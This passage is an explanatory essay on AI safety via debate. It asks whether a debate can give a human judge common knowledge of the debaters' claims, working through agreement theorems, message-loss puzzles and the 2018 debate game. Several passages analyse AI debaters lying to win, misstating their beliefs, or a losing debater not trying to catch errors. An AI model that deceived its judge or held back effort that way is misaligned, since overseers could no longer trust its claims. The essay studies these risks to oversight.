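# Can AI debate give a human judge common knowledge of the debaters' claims?

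## What debate is, and what common knowledge would require of it

In AI safety, debate is a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisor. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a weaker judge, who picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

A debate ends with a verdict on who won, which doesn't establish what the judge has learned. The judge may have picked the right side without knowing that its claim is true, or may know the claim is true without knowing what the debaters believe. Or the judge and debaters may have common knowledge of the claim, which in philosophy and game theory means that they all know it, they all know that they all know it, and so on without end. The question is how close a debate can bring them to common knowledge.

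### The debate game

Debate is meant to address the problem of scalable oversight. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes this as the problem of giving an AI system good feedback on work that the supervisor can neither do nor check. His example is a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. A supervisor who does not understand the science cannot tell a sound report from one that is merely plausible, and so cannot reliably reward the sound one.

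Irving and colleagues introduce debate by starting with easier cases. If a person can do a task, an AI system can learn it by imitation. If a person cannot do the task but can recognise it done well, as with a robot doing a backflip, the system can learn from the person's ratings of its attempts. Rating becomes unreliable when an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether it is real. The first system should therefore get to reply, and the second to answer that reply, until the dispute reaches something the person can decide.

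In the simplest version of the game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, though both may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, for example by choosing the debater who "said the most useful true thing". One debater's win is the other's loss, and each is trained to win, so the verdict serves as the training signal. After training, users can take a debater's opening answer without running the debate.

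The standard example is a question about where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Because the judge may have changed sides at every step, the debate continues even if the judge feels ready to decide. It ends when one debater resigns because they no longer believe another statement would change the judge's mind.

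The debate leaves out much that a traveller would want to know about Bali and Alaska, because the debaters follow a single line of dispute. A debater who drops that line has admitted defeat. Alice would do so if she announced at her second turn that Hawaii would be better still. Irving and colleagues concede that this is unnatural by the standards of human discussion, where both sides learn from each other as they talk, but they are interested in debaters at the end of training, who already bring the best arguments available. The rules don't require the debaters to pool what they know or to end up agreeing, which matters a good deal for common knowledge.

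### Knowing, and knowing that others know

The usual formal treatment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) sets out at length, begins with a set of possible states of the world. A claim corresponds to the set of states in which it is true, and such a set goes by the name of an event. A person's information divides the states into cells: two states share a cell if the person cannot tell them apart. This division is the person's partition. The person knows an event E, in a given state, if the whole cell containing that state lies inside E. With Hᵢ(ω) for the cell of person i that contains the state ω, the definition reads

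Kᵢ(E) = {ω : Hᵢ(ω) ⊆ E}.

The set of states in which i knows E, written Kᵢ(E), is itself an event, so another person can know it or not know it. Whatever a person knows is true, because the person's cell always contains the actual state.

An event E is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it. Let K¹(E) be the event that everyone knows E, K²(E) the event that everyone knows K¹(E), and so on. E is common knowledge when all of these hold.

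*Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) illustrates the gap between the two with an old puzzle about muddy children, simplified to two children, here called Ann and Ben. Both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. There are four possible states.

| True state | Ann cannot rule out | Ben cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| both muddy | both, only Ben | both, only Ann |
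| only Ann muddy | only Ann, neither | both, only Ann |
| only Ben muddy | both, only Ben | only Ben, neither |
| neither muddy | only Ann, neither | only Ben, neither |

In the true state, the top row, Ann sees mud on Ben, so she knows that at least one child is muddy. Ben knows it too, which makes it mutual knowledge. But it is not common knowledge, because Ann does not know that Ben knows it. She cannot rule out that only Ben is muddy. In that state, Ben would see a clean forehead on Ann and could not rule out that both children are clean.

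Now a teacher, whose honesty neither child doubts, says in front of both that at least one forehead is muddy. Each child already knew that, but the announcement changes their partitions. A child who saw a clean forehead would now know that the mud was on their own, so both children can distinguish "neither" from every other state. Ann knows that Ben knows at least one forehead is muddy, Ben knows that Ann knows it, and so on at every level. If the teacher then asks whether they know that they are muddy, and neither can say, each can infer from the other's silence that both are.

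In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann gave a test for common knowledge that uses only the partitions, so nobody has to check infinitely many levels one at a time. The test starts with the true state, adds every state that some member of the group cannot tell apart from it, and repeats this for each added state until there are no new ones. The resulting set is a cell of the finest common coarsening, the most detailed partition whose cells never split a cell of any member's partition. An event is common knowledge exactly when this cell lies inside it. Before the teacher speaks, one can step from "both" to "only Ben" to "neither", and the cell contains all four states. Afterwards it contains only the three states in which someone is muddy.

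People can have common knowledge without thinking through its infinitely many levels. This matters for a human judge, since people, as Aaronson remarks, struggle to reason reliably past three or four. In his 1969 account, the philosopher David Lewis needed only a suitable public fact, such as an announcement made in everyone's hearing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the account, everyone must know this fact and be able to infer from it both that everyone knows it and that the claim in question is true. The levels then follow. Lewis also required the members of the group to share their standards of reasoning and background information, and to know that they do, so that each can count on the others to draw the same conclusions.

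That condition is hard to meet in debate because the judge is supposed to be weaker than the debaters. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters may narrow their disagreement to one small inference and find that the judge doesn't understand the concepts it uses. The transcript can then settle the dispute for both debaters but leave the judge no better able to decide it.

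Certainty is rare outside puzzles, and game theorists often work with a weaker notion, common p-belief, which Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced in 1989. It replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least p" throughout the chain. At p = 0.9, a judge and two debaters have a common p-belief in a claim if each of them gives it at least 90 per cent, each gives at least 90 per cent to the proposition that all of them do, and so on. High confidence in the claim is not enough. If the judge is 95 per cent sure of it but sees only an even chance that the losing debater believes it, the second condition fails. Unlike common knowledge, a common p-belief can be false for any p below 1.

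### What the transcript makes common knowledge

Suppose a debater writes a claim C that the judge cannot check directly. "Common knowledge of the debaters' claims" could mean common knowledge that the debater wrote C, common knowledge that C is true, or common knowledge of how probable each debater thinks C is.

That the debater said C becomes common knowledge automatically, provided the transcript is public. Everyone reads the same text, and everyone knows that the others have read it. (Even this lapses when developers skip the debate after training and hand users a bare answer.)

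The teacher's announcement made its content common knowledge because the children could rely on it to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* say this about a version of the puzzle with a cook and some messy diners, where the cook's words produce common knowledge, rather than just common belief, on the assumption that the cook is telling the truth. A debate cannot start from that assumption, because people who could assume the debaters were honest would not need a judge. A debater earns its reward by winning. If it would have written C whether or not C was true, and the rest of the transcript would have read the same, then the judge's cell after the debate contains both states where C is true and states where C is false, so the judge does not know C.

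Both debaters knowing C is not enough for common knowledge. The judge's cell lies inside a cell of the common coarsening, as does each debater's, so if any one of the three cannot rule out that C is false, C is not common knowledge among them. The judge's cell shrinks only to the extent that one of the debaters would have written something different had C been false. Most of what follows about incentives and rules concerns whether a debater would have done so.

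The judge can check some of what debaters write. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's own announcement of the method, describes debaters who narrow their dispute to simpler and simpler facts until they reach one the judge can settle. If the judge checks this last sub-claim, the leaf, in full view of the debaters, the leaf may well become common knowledge. C becomes common knowledge only if the judge can also rule out every state in which the leaf is true and C is false, and both debaters can count on the judge to do so.

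The debaters' probabilities are no easier to infer from what they write. A debater that gives C a probability of 95 per cent and one that gives it 20 per cent may write the same confident sentence, if that sentence is the most likely to win. If C is common knowledge, then it is also common knowledge that all parties give C probability 1. But it could be common knowledge that both debaters give C 90 per cent even though C is false. Aumann's agreement theorem, a result about when people who start from the same prior beliefs must end with the same opinion, assumes common knowledge of probabilities.

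Because nobody can know a falsehood, a false claim can never be common knowledge. If Alice says that Alaska is the best destination and Bob says that Bali is, at most one of their claims can become common knowledge, however good the debate. Lewis used the term more loosely, and later called it "unfortunate" because his account did not ensure that what he called common knowledge was true. Common p-belief falls between these two senses, because when p is above one half, the judge and debaters cannot have common p-belief in both of two contradictory claims, but they can have it in the false one.

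### From a correct verdict to common knowledge

These distinctions let us rank the possible outcomes. The weakest is a correct verdict, in which the judge awards the win to the debater whose claim is true. The judge need not believe the claim to do this. Irving and colleagues would let the judge punish a debater for a misleading point that its opponent has exposed, even if the ruling leaves the original question unanswered. A judge may also be right by luck, or by following a rule of thumb that works more often than not. That could be enough for training if the verdicts are right often enough. OpenAI did not guarantee this, and acknowledged that the debaters might never arrive at correct statements and that human judges might be too weak to decide even the simplest disputed facts, or might believe whatever they wanted to.

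One step up, the judge knows the claim, meaning that the judge's information rules out every state in which it is false. A firm but mistaken belief is not knowledge, and neither is a correct verdict that the judge would have given just as readily to a liar. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman sets a somewhat higher aim, that whenever people rely on a system's answer, the answer should trace back to a setting in which a human fully understood why it was correct. A person can know that a claim is true without fully understanding why, for example by looking up a theorem in a trustworthy textbook.

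At the highest level, the judge and both debaters, including the loser, have common knowledge of the claim. If it became common knowledge that Bali was the better choice, Alice would know it, and Bob and the judge would know that she knew. She would either have changed her mind during the debate or have kept arguing for Alaska while everyone could see that she knew better. A judge who only has to grade the debate doesn't need common knowledge. It matters for coordination, where each party's best action depends on what it expects the others to do. A judge would have use for it when acting with the debaters on a plan that fails unless they all rely on the same claim.

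Researchers disagree about whether common knowledge is relevant to debate. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) lists common knowledge among the foundations that debate implicitly shares with agreement theory, the mathematics of how rational parties with different information come to hold the same view. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, holds that debate is meant to let a judge supervise claims well even if the judge never understands them.

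## How honest exchange of opinions produces common knowledge

Debaters choose their arguments to win. It is easier to see how common knowledge arises in a conversation that nobody is trying to win, where the parties honestly tell each other how probable they think a claim is and know the others are honest too. Game theorists have studied such conversations since the 1970s. Their results are surprisingly strong, but they rest on assumptions that debate may not meet.

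### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann published his agreement theorem in 1976, in the same paper as his test for common knowledge. Two people, again Ann and Ben, start with a common prior, meaning they agree on the probability of every state before either gets private information. Each then learns which cell of their own partition contains the true state and uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior, the probability of an event E given that cell. If Ann's posterior a and Ben's posterior b are common knowledge, then a = b. This holds even if Ann and Ben have seen different evidence and neither knows what kind of evidence the other has.

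The proof takes a few lines. Let M be the cell of the finest common coarsening that contains the true state. Since a is common knowledge, Ann's posterior is a everywhere in M. M consists of whole cells of hers, and in each such cell C

P(E ∩ C) = a · P(C).

Adding these equations over all her cells in M gives P(E ∩ M) = a · P(M), so a is the probability of E given M. The same sum over Ben's cells shows that b is also the probability of E given M. The common prior matters because both sums use the same P.

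The theorem applies only if Ann and Ben already have common knowledge of their posteriors. It does not explain how they would get that common knowledge.

### Reaching common knowledge by stating opinions

Two people can gain common knowledge of each other's opinions by talking. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) considers two people with a common prior whose information partitions have finitely many cells. They take turns announcing their posteriors, and each updates on what the other has just said. They always arrive at the same posterior after finitely many rounds.

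For example, suppose there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Ann's partition is 123, 456, 789 and Ben's is 1234, 5678, 9, and each knows the other's partition. The event E is that the state is 3 or 4. The true state is 1, so E is false, but neither of them knows that. Ann can't tell 1, 2 and 3 apart, and only 3 is in E, so she says the probability of E is 1/3. Ben can't rule out 1, 2, 3 or 4, and two of these are in E, so he says 1/2. The conversation then runs as follows.

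| Announcement | States it rules out | States left to someone who has heard only the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9, where she would have said 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Ben: 1/2 | 5, 6, where he would have said 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Ann: 1/3 | 4, where she would have said 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Ben: 1/3 | none | 1, 2, 3 |

Ann's second announcement changes Ben's mind. If the state were 4, she would have started with 4, 5 and 6 as the possible states, Ben's answer would have eliminated 5 and 6, and she would now be certain of E. Since she says 1/3 again, Ben can rule out 4, and his posterior falls to 1/3. His last announcement rules out nothing, because he would make it in all three remaining states. At that point both posteriors are common knowledge, and they are equal.

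Before each of the first two announcements, the listener already knew what the speaker would say. Ann knew that Ben would say 1/2, because 1, 2 and 3 all lie in the same cell of his partition. Ben knew that Ann would say 1/3, because she would say it in state 4 as well. The two posteriors were therefore mutual knowledge but still differed, which shows that Aumann's theorem needs more than mutual knowledge. Ben could not rule out state 4, where Ann would not have known what he was going to say. As with the teacher and the muddy children, saying aloud what both already knew removed the possibility that Ann did not know Ben's posterior.

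A stranger who shares the prior but has no private information can follow the exchange. The stranger starts with a probability of 2/9. After each announcement, the stranger's probability equals the one just announced, because the remaining states are exactly those in which the speaker would have announced it. By the end, the stranger agrees with both experts without having seen their evidence. This is about as much as a weak judge could hope for, but it requires that the speakers be honest and that the stranger know what each would have said in every state.

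Someone who did not follow the reasoning might have mistaken Ann's second 1/3 for stubbornness. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed more extreme cases, in which both parties repeat the same conflicting posteriors for as many rounds as one likes and agree only at the last step.

### How long the conversation takes

If agreement could take arbitrarily long, the result would have little practical interest. *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two people with a common prior who take turns announcing their posteriors will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. For example, 64 messages are enough for agreement to within 25 percentage points with probability 75 per cent. Aaronson had expected to show instead that honest people might go on disagreeing simply because talking takes too long.

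The bound contains no term for how much the two people know. Ann may have read one article or a thousand, but her posterior is still a single number between 0 and 1, and the proof only tracks how far such numbers can move. Suppose Ann announces 50 per cent, and Ben, combining this with his private information, will land on either 30 or 70 per cent with equal chances. The average is still 50 per cent, as it has to be, since Ann would already have allowed for any predictable shift. But the average of the squares has gone up from 0.25 to 0.29, and the increase is the square of the gap between them, 0.2². In general, if a is the posterior Ann has just announced and b is Ben's after hearing it,

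mean(b²) − mean(a²) = mean((b − a)²),

with all averages taken over the common prior. As long as the two differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the mean square by more than δε². It can never exceed 1, so the disagreement has to end within 1/(δε²) messages.

An exact probability can have infinitely many digits, so Aaronson replaced the numbers in the messages with three words. Ann and Ben both work out what the stranger who has heard only the conversation would believe, and each says "high", "low" or "medium" according to how their own posterior compares with the stranger's. The number of messages still grows only in proportion to 1/(δε²).

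The probability 1 − δ comes from the common prior, so Ann and Ben have good reason to expect to agree, but no guarantee. If their shared prior is badly wrong about the world, the true state may be one in which they don't agree. Aaronson's procedure for people with limited computing power also takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he concedes is impractical.

Real arguments also don't look like this. If Ben puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent and Ann replies that she puts it at 90, then on Aaronson's analysis she should expect his next estimate to average 90 per cent. Hardly anyone enters an argument expecting that. One way people fall outside the theorem, he notes, is by defending an opinion for sport, as high-school debaters do.

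### Agreeing on a poor answer

Nothing so far guarantees that Ann and Ben will agree on a good opinion. Suppose each tosses a fair coin in private, and the claim is that the two coins landed differently. Ann gives the claim probability 1/2 whether she has heads or tails, and so does Ben. Neither learns anything about the other's coin from these announcements, so they can go on saying 1/2 forever. They have common knowledge of each other's posteriors from the beginning, but they never find out whether the claim is true, even though their two results together would settle it.

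*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) uses this example to distinguish agreement from accuracy. In the paper, a posterior is accurate if it is close to what Ann and Ben would believe if they pooled all their information, which is the best anyone could do with what the two of them know.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that cases like the coin example are rare, in the sense that for almost every prior, a single exchange leads to the pooled posterior. If Ann's coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, Ben will say 49 per cent when he has heads and 51 per cent when he has tails. Ann can then tell from his answer how his coin landed, and so whether the claim is true. But this works only if he gives exact numbers. If Ben rounds to the nearest ten per cent, he says 50 per cent either way, and they again learn nothing from the exchange.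 People who state probabilities usually round them, so the rarity result is less reassuring than it sounds.

Frongillo and colleagues give a condition under which agreement does imply accuracy. Ann's and Ben's information must be substitutes, which means that what Ann knows improves a forecast less for someone who already knows what Ben knows. In the extreme case, both have seen the same evidence, so the second copy adds nothing. The coins are at the other extreme. Ann's coin alone does not reduce a forecast's mean squared error, but for someone who has seen Ben's coin, it reduces the error from 1/4 to zero. The condition must hold at the outset and also after any possible conversation has narrowed down what Ann and Ben might each know.

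Under this condition, if the mean of (a − b)²/4 is at most ε, each party's mean squared distance from the pooled posterior is at most 10ε^(1/3), whatever protocol brought them to agree. Roughly, if the two nearly agree, Ben can usually guess which narrow range Ann's posterior falls in, so he would learn little from being told it. Once the range is known, the rest of Ann's information changes her posterior only slightly, so it is worth little to somebody without Ben's information. Because their information is substitutable, it is worth no more to Ben.

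The guarantee is loose, however. Ensuring a typical error of ten percentage points requires an ε of a billionth, which puts the two posteriors within about a hundredth of a percentage point of each other. Substitutable information also ensures that parties who have come close to agreement stay fairly close. Without this condition, Aaronson warns, two people may nearly agree for many rounds and then disagree violently.

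Many disputes that debate is meant for don't satisfy the condition. In the vacation example, Alice might know how long the passport office takes and Bob might know the departure date, but neither fact alone settles whether the passport will arrive in time. Two honest advisers who exchanged only probabilities could agree on a middling figure without ever combining the two facts. They would settle the question if they stated their reasons. A debate transcript has an advantage over the conversations in Aumann's tradition because it includes the debaters' reasons.

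### When messages can get lost

So far every announcement has arrived, and everyone has known that it arrived. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) examines what happens otherwise, starting from an old puzzle about two generals. They are camped on separate hills and will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn. He will not attack unless he knows that B received the message, so B sends back an acknowledgement. But B will not attack unless he knows that the acknowledgement arrived. Each successful trip adds one level of "he knows that I know", but no number of trips is enough for them to attack.

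Halpern and Moses proved that the generals can attack only if they have common knowledge that they are attacking, and that they cannot get it. When delivery is not guaranteed, the only facts that can become common knowledge are those that would have become so even if no messages had been delivered. The sender of the last message to arrive cannot tell whether it arrived, so if the generals had common knowledge after it arrived, they would also have had it if that message had been lost. The same argument applies to each earlier message, back to the first.

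When a fact becomes common knowledge, everyone's information has to change at the same moment. Even a perfectly reliable messenger may therefore fail to produce common knowledge if nobody knows exactly when he arrives.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989, with his electronic mail game, that even a long chain of confirmations may not come close to common knowledge in practice. Two players each choose A or B. A is the right choice in the more likely of two situations, and B is right in the other. Both players gain if they both choose correctly, but a player who chooses B alone loses more than that gain. Only the first player sees which situation they are in. If B is right, her computer notifies the second player's, his confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a tiny chance of being lost.

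In the only equilibrium in which the first player chooses A when A is right, both players choose A however many messages get through. If the second player has heard nothing, he chooses A because it is probably right. If the first player has sent one message and received no reply, her message is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply, because a reply can be lost only if her message got through. She therefore thinks that he has probably heard nothing and will choose A, so choosing B is too risky. If the second player has sent one confirmation and heard no more, he reasons the same way about her, and the same argument applies after any number of messages.

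Monderer and Samet's weaker notion, common p-belief, explains what went wrong and how to avoid it. Suppose that the first player sends a single message over a channel that works 99 per cent of the time, and neither player expects a confirmation. If the message arrives, the second player is certain of the situation, and the first is 99 per cent sure that he has received it. Each is also at least 99 per cent sure that the other is in this position, so they have common 0.99-belief that B is right, and they can both choose it unless the loss from choosing B alone is enormous. Automatic confirmations undermine this confidence, because a player who is waiting for a missing reply is less than 50 per cent sure that her last message arrived. A single message that leaves both players confident can therefore be more useful than a long series of confirmations that adds levels of knowledge but then breaks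 off.

Aumann's theorem still holds approximately when common p-belief replaces common knowledge. Monderer and Samet showed that if two people with a common prior have common p-belief in each other's posteriors, the posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p), which is two percentage points when p is 0.99.

In a debate, the judge and debaters should easily reach a common p-belief, with p close to 1, about what the debaters wrote, though some doubt may remain about whether the judge read every line of the transcript. It is harder to reach one about what the debaters know but have not written down.

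### Doing without a common prior

It is a strong assumption that a person and an AI system have a common prior, and Nayebi drops it. In his framework, N agents, which can be people or AI systems, have to agree on M questions. Each question has an answer between 0 and 1 that depends on which of up to D states the world is in. Each agent has its own prior, and ν measures how far apart the priors are, with ν = 0 if they are the same. The agents succeed if, on each question, any two of them have expectations within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

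In Nayebi's procedure, the agents first exchange expectations until their remaining uncertainty is small enough for some common prior to fit all their posteriors. They then adopt that prior and continue as in Aaronson's protocol. The current version gives these bounds, up to constant factors.

| Bound | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | Nayebi's own procedure | MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |
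| Lower | every protocol, on the hardest questions | MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| Lower | protocols that keep the final posteriors closer together than the priors were | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Lower | protocols that first settle on a common prior, with each bit shifting the evidence by a limited factor | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |

The upper bound counts messages and the lower bounds count bits, because a message can be an exact number, which can carry any number of bits. Nayebi also shows that coarse messages such as "high", "medium" or "low" work equally well, so the difference in units matters little.

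The important difference from Aaronson's result is the term D, the number of states. For one question and a fixed number of agents, the upper bound on messages is of the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²). The first term covers the messages agents need to find a common prior, and the second covers those they need to agree once they share one. In the worst case, each round of messages removes only a little uncertainty for a single agent, and the agents may need about D such rounds. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts produce more than a billion states.

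These figures assume that the agents have unlimited computing power. Nayebi gives a procedure for agents with limited computing power. Even for two agents with a common prior and tolerances as loose as ε = δ = 1/2, it could take a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits to make their conversation hard to tell from one between perfect reasoners. This is an upper bound for one procedure, so a faster procedure may exist.

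### Does debate fit the framework?

Nayebi presents debate as a special case. An earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), spells out the translation. The two debaters are the agents, so N = 2, and they have no common prior. They must agree exactly, so ε and δ are both 0. The requirement that they converge replaces the external judge.

This is hard to reconcile with Irving and colleagues' game, where the debaters never have to agree. Alice can lose while still believing that Alaska is the better destination, and the debate has worked if Bali really is better. Setting ε and δ to 0 also makes the upper bound infinite, so the bound is uninformative in the case it is supposed to cover.

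Even if one allowed some tolerance, the upper bound would have a more basic problem, because it assumes that agents report their expectations sincerely. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi described the agents as cooperative and perfectly rational, and concluded that whatever is inefficient even for them should be avoided in practice. Debaters compete, so they may have reason to misstate their beliefs, and the proof does not show that they would converge. The framework seems better suited to protocols in which AI advisers work towards consensus.

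The lower bounds still apply when the debaters are adversaries, provided the debate is supposed to end in agreement, because such a debate is one of the protocols they cover. They do not apply to the verdict, since a judge who names a winner transmits only one bit and may be right about the winner while all three parties hold different posteriors. The most general lower bound is not much of an obstacle to agreement on a single claim. With one question and three parties, it grows only like log(1/ε), and the logarithm is about seven bits for agreement to within one per cent. The bound that depends on D is more serious, but it covers only one class of protocols. Nayebi does not treat his results as a case against debate. In his summary for a wider audience, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, he recommends protocols with several rounds of interaction, including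 debate, for checking the situations where safety matters most.

One could improve the translation by counting the judge as a third agent. The judge would then have to announce a probability and revise it as the debate went on, which would show the debaters what the judge believed, whereas in the original game they learn only who won. Aumann, Aaronson and Nayebi also all require every agent, which would now include the judge, to know the others' partitions and therefore what each would have said in every possible state. Ben could cross out state 4 only because he knew that Ann would have said 1 there. A judge who is weaker than the debaters can hardly know what they would have written if the claim had been false, especially when what they write depends on what they think will win.

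## The original debate game and what its verdict tells the judge

The 2018 debate game requires much less of a judge than Aumann's theorem does. The judge needs to know only that if one debater had made a false claim, the other would have refuted it, not what each would have written in every possible state. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They add that experiments are needed to determine whether this is true in a particular setting.

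### One path through a tree of arguments

Each statement in a debate has many possible replies, and together these form a tree of all possible debates. The right answer may depend on the whole tree, which is far too large to read. A single debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that this path is evidence about the whole tree if both debaters are strong, because each picks the most damaging reply available at every turn. Any objection Bob didn't raise would then be no better than the one he did.

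"AI safety via debate" compares debate to the board game Go. Whether an opening move is good depends on a vast number of continuations, but a novice can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. The result is some evidence about the move. A game between two beginners would be much weaker evidence, though the novice might not notice any difference in the play.

To make the idea precise, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. The debaters have unlimited computing power. What H can decide then depends on how many statements it receives.

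| Statements | Alice's claim is true if | Problems H can decide |
|---|---|---|
| none | H accepts q | P |
| x from Alice | for some x, H accepts | NP |
| x from Alice, y from Bob | for some x and every y, H accepts | Σ₂P |
| polynomially many, in turn | for some x₀, every x₁, some x₂ and so on, H accepts | PSPACE |

NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check. If Alice speaks alone, she can establish only claims that have a short, easy-to-check proof. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. No short list of moves can prove this, because a winning strategy has to cover every reply. In a debate, Bob supplies the reply that matters most, and H can ignore the rest.

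The proof relies on a textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written in the form in the last row of the table. Alice chooses the statements marked "some" and Bob those marked "every". Alice has a strategy that wins whatever Bob does if the claim is true, and Bob has such a strategy against Alice if it is false.

The judge, however, sees only one debate, not the debaters' full strategies. Alice can win with a false claim if Bob plays badly, so whether the verdict is right depends on how well the loser played. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

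### Checking one number in a million

The paper's example is a dispute over how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, but adding up a list works the same way and is easier to follow. Alice claims a total for a list of 2²⁰ numbers, a little over a million. The judge can look up any number on the list but has no time to add them all. So Alice states a sum for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two sums add up to her total. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice splits that half in two, and so on. After 20 rounds a single number is left. The judge looks it up, and Alice wins if it matches her claim.

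Here is the game with only eight numbers: 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6. They add up to 31, but Alice claims 32.

| Round | Alice's two sums | True sums | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 and 23 | 9 and 22 | 5, 9, 2, 6 |
| 2 | 14 and 9 | 14 and 8 | 2, 6 |
| 3 | 2 and 7 | 2 and 6 | the last number |

The judge looks up the last number and finds a 6 where Alice said 7, so Bob wins. Two correct sums cannot add up to a wrong total, so Alice had to misstate at least one sum in every round, and Bob only had to keep choosing a false one. If Alice had claimed the correct total, 31, and split it honestly, Bob would have had no false sum to choose.

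Suppose instead that Alice wins the full-sized game. The judge has checked 20 additions and one number, and has not looked at the other 1,048,575 numbers. Her total could be wrong by any amount, with the whole error in one of those unchecked numbers. If Bob had tossed a coin to choose each half, he would have found that error about once in a million debates. Nearly all of the judge's confidence therefore depends on the belief that Bob would have caught Alice if she had lied.

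A loss for Alice is more direct evidence, because the judge has seen that one of her numbers is false, and it doesn't matter how Bob found it. Her total may still be right, since a careless debater can state a correct total and split it wrongly.

### How far the judge should trust a win

Suppose the judge starts with a probability of 1/2 that Alice's total is wrong, and that Bob exposes a wrong total with probability c. A correct total always survives if Alice splits it honestly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her total is correct, given that it survived, is

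0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − c)) = 1/(2 − c).

If Bob has a 90 per cent chance of finding an error when there is one, and he finds none, the judge's confidence rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. If he has a 50 per cent chance, it rises to only about 0.67, and if he never finds errors, it stays at 0.5. The transcript can be identical in all three cases.

The number c depends on both Bob's skill and his motive, since he has to find the error and want to point it out. The zero-sum rule is meant to give him the motive. Irving and colleagues warn that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to lie in ways he cannot refute, so they propose using the same trained network for both debaters. That makes the two equally strong, but it does not make c high, because two copies of a network are likely to share blind spots and some arguments contain errors that neither debater can find.

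The 2018 paper includes one small experiment on how often the honest player wins, using images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate version, two players who saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge then decided which of the two digits was more likely. The honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time, even though the liar got credit for the best of its nine possible lies.

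This improvement came partly from the judge having to choose between only two digits. When the judge chose among all ten, and the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, accuracy was 74.4 per cent. The players were also search programs that could try out moves on the judge, and they could not lie about a pixel. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what c would be for trained debaters who argue in words.

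### Whether the others share the judge's belief

Even if the judge is right to put c at 0.9, the debaters might not share the resulting belief. Suppose that Bob understands nine out of ten questions perfectly and finds nothing wrong on the tenth, whatever Alice says. Alice always knows whether her total is right, but can't tell whether Bob has understood. She loses if her total is wrong and Bob understands, and survives in the other three cases.

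| Alice's total | Does Bob understand? | Probability before the debate | Probability once Alice has survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | yes | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| right | no | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| wrong | no | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The judge gives Alice's total a probability of 0.91, the sum of the first two rows. Bob never agrees with that figure, because his probability is 1 if he understood the question and still 1/2 if he didn't. The judge cannot tell from the transcript whether he understood it, so Bob's posterior is not common knowledge between them, and Aumann's theorem does not imply that they agree.

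In the first case, the judge is over 90 per cent sure that the total is right, but puts the probability that Bob is convinced at only about 0.82. All three therefore have common p-belief that the total is right only for p up to about 0.82, so they do not have common 0.9-belief in it.

This calculation also assumes that everyone knows the figures in the table and knows that the others know them. If Alice thinks the judge believes Bob finds half of all errors, she will expect the judge's confidence to be 0.67. But if the judge privately suspects Bob has stopped trying, the judge may be no more confident than before the debate, and neither debater will know it. The judge's belief is therefore common knowledge among all three only if Bob's skill and motive are also common knowledge.

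Developers could publish the rule they use to reward the debaters, but the debaters' skill is harder to make public. Even if developers tested Bob on questions with known answers and announced his score, everyone would still have to agree that the score also reflects his skill on questions whose answers nobody can check.

### How little the judge has to read

In the sum game, the judge checks 20 additions and one number. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can check even less. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and transcript combined, in a debate where the honest side can always force the right verdict. The transcript can be any length.

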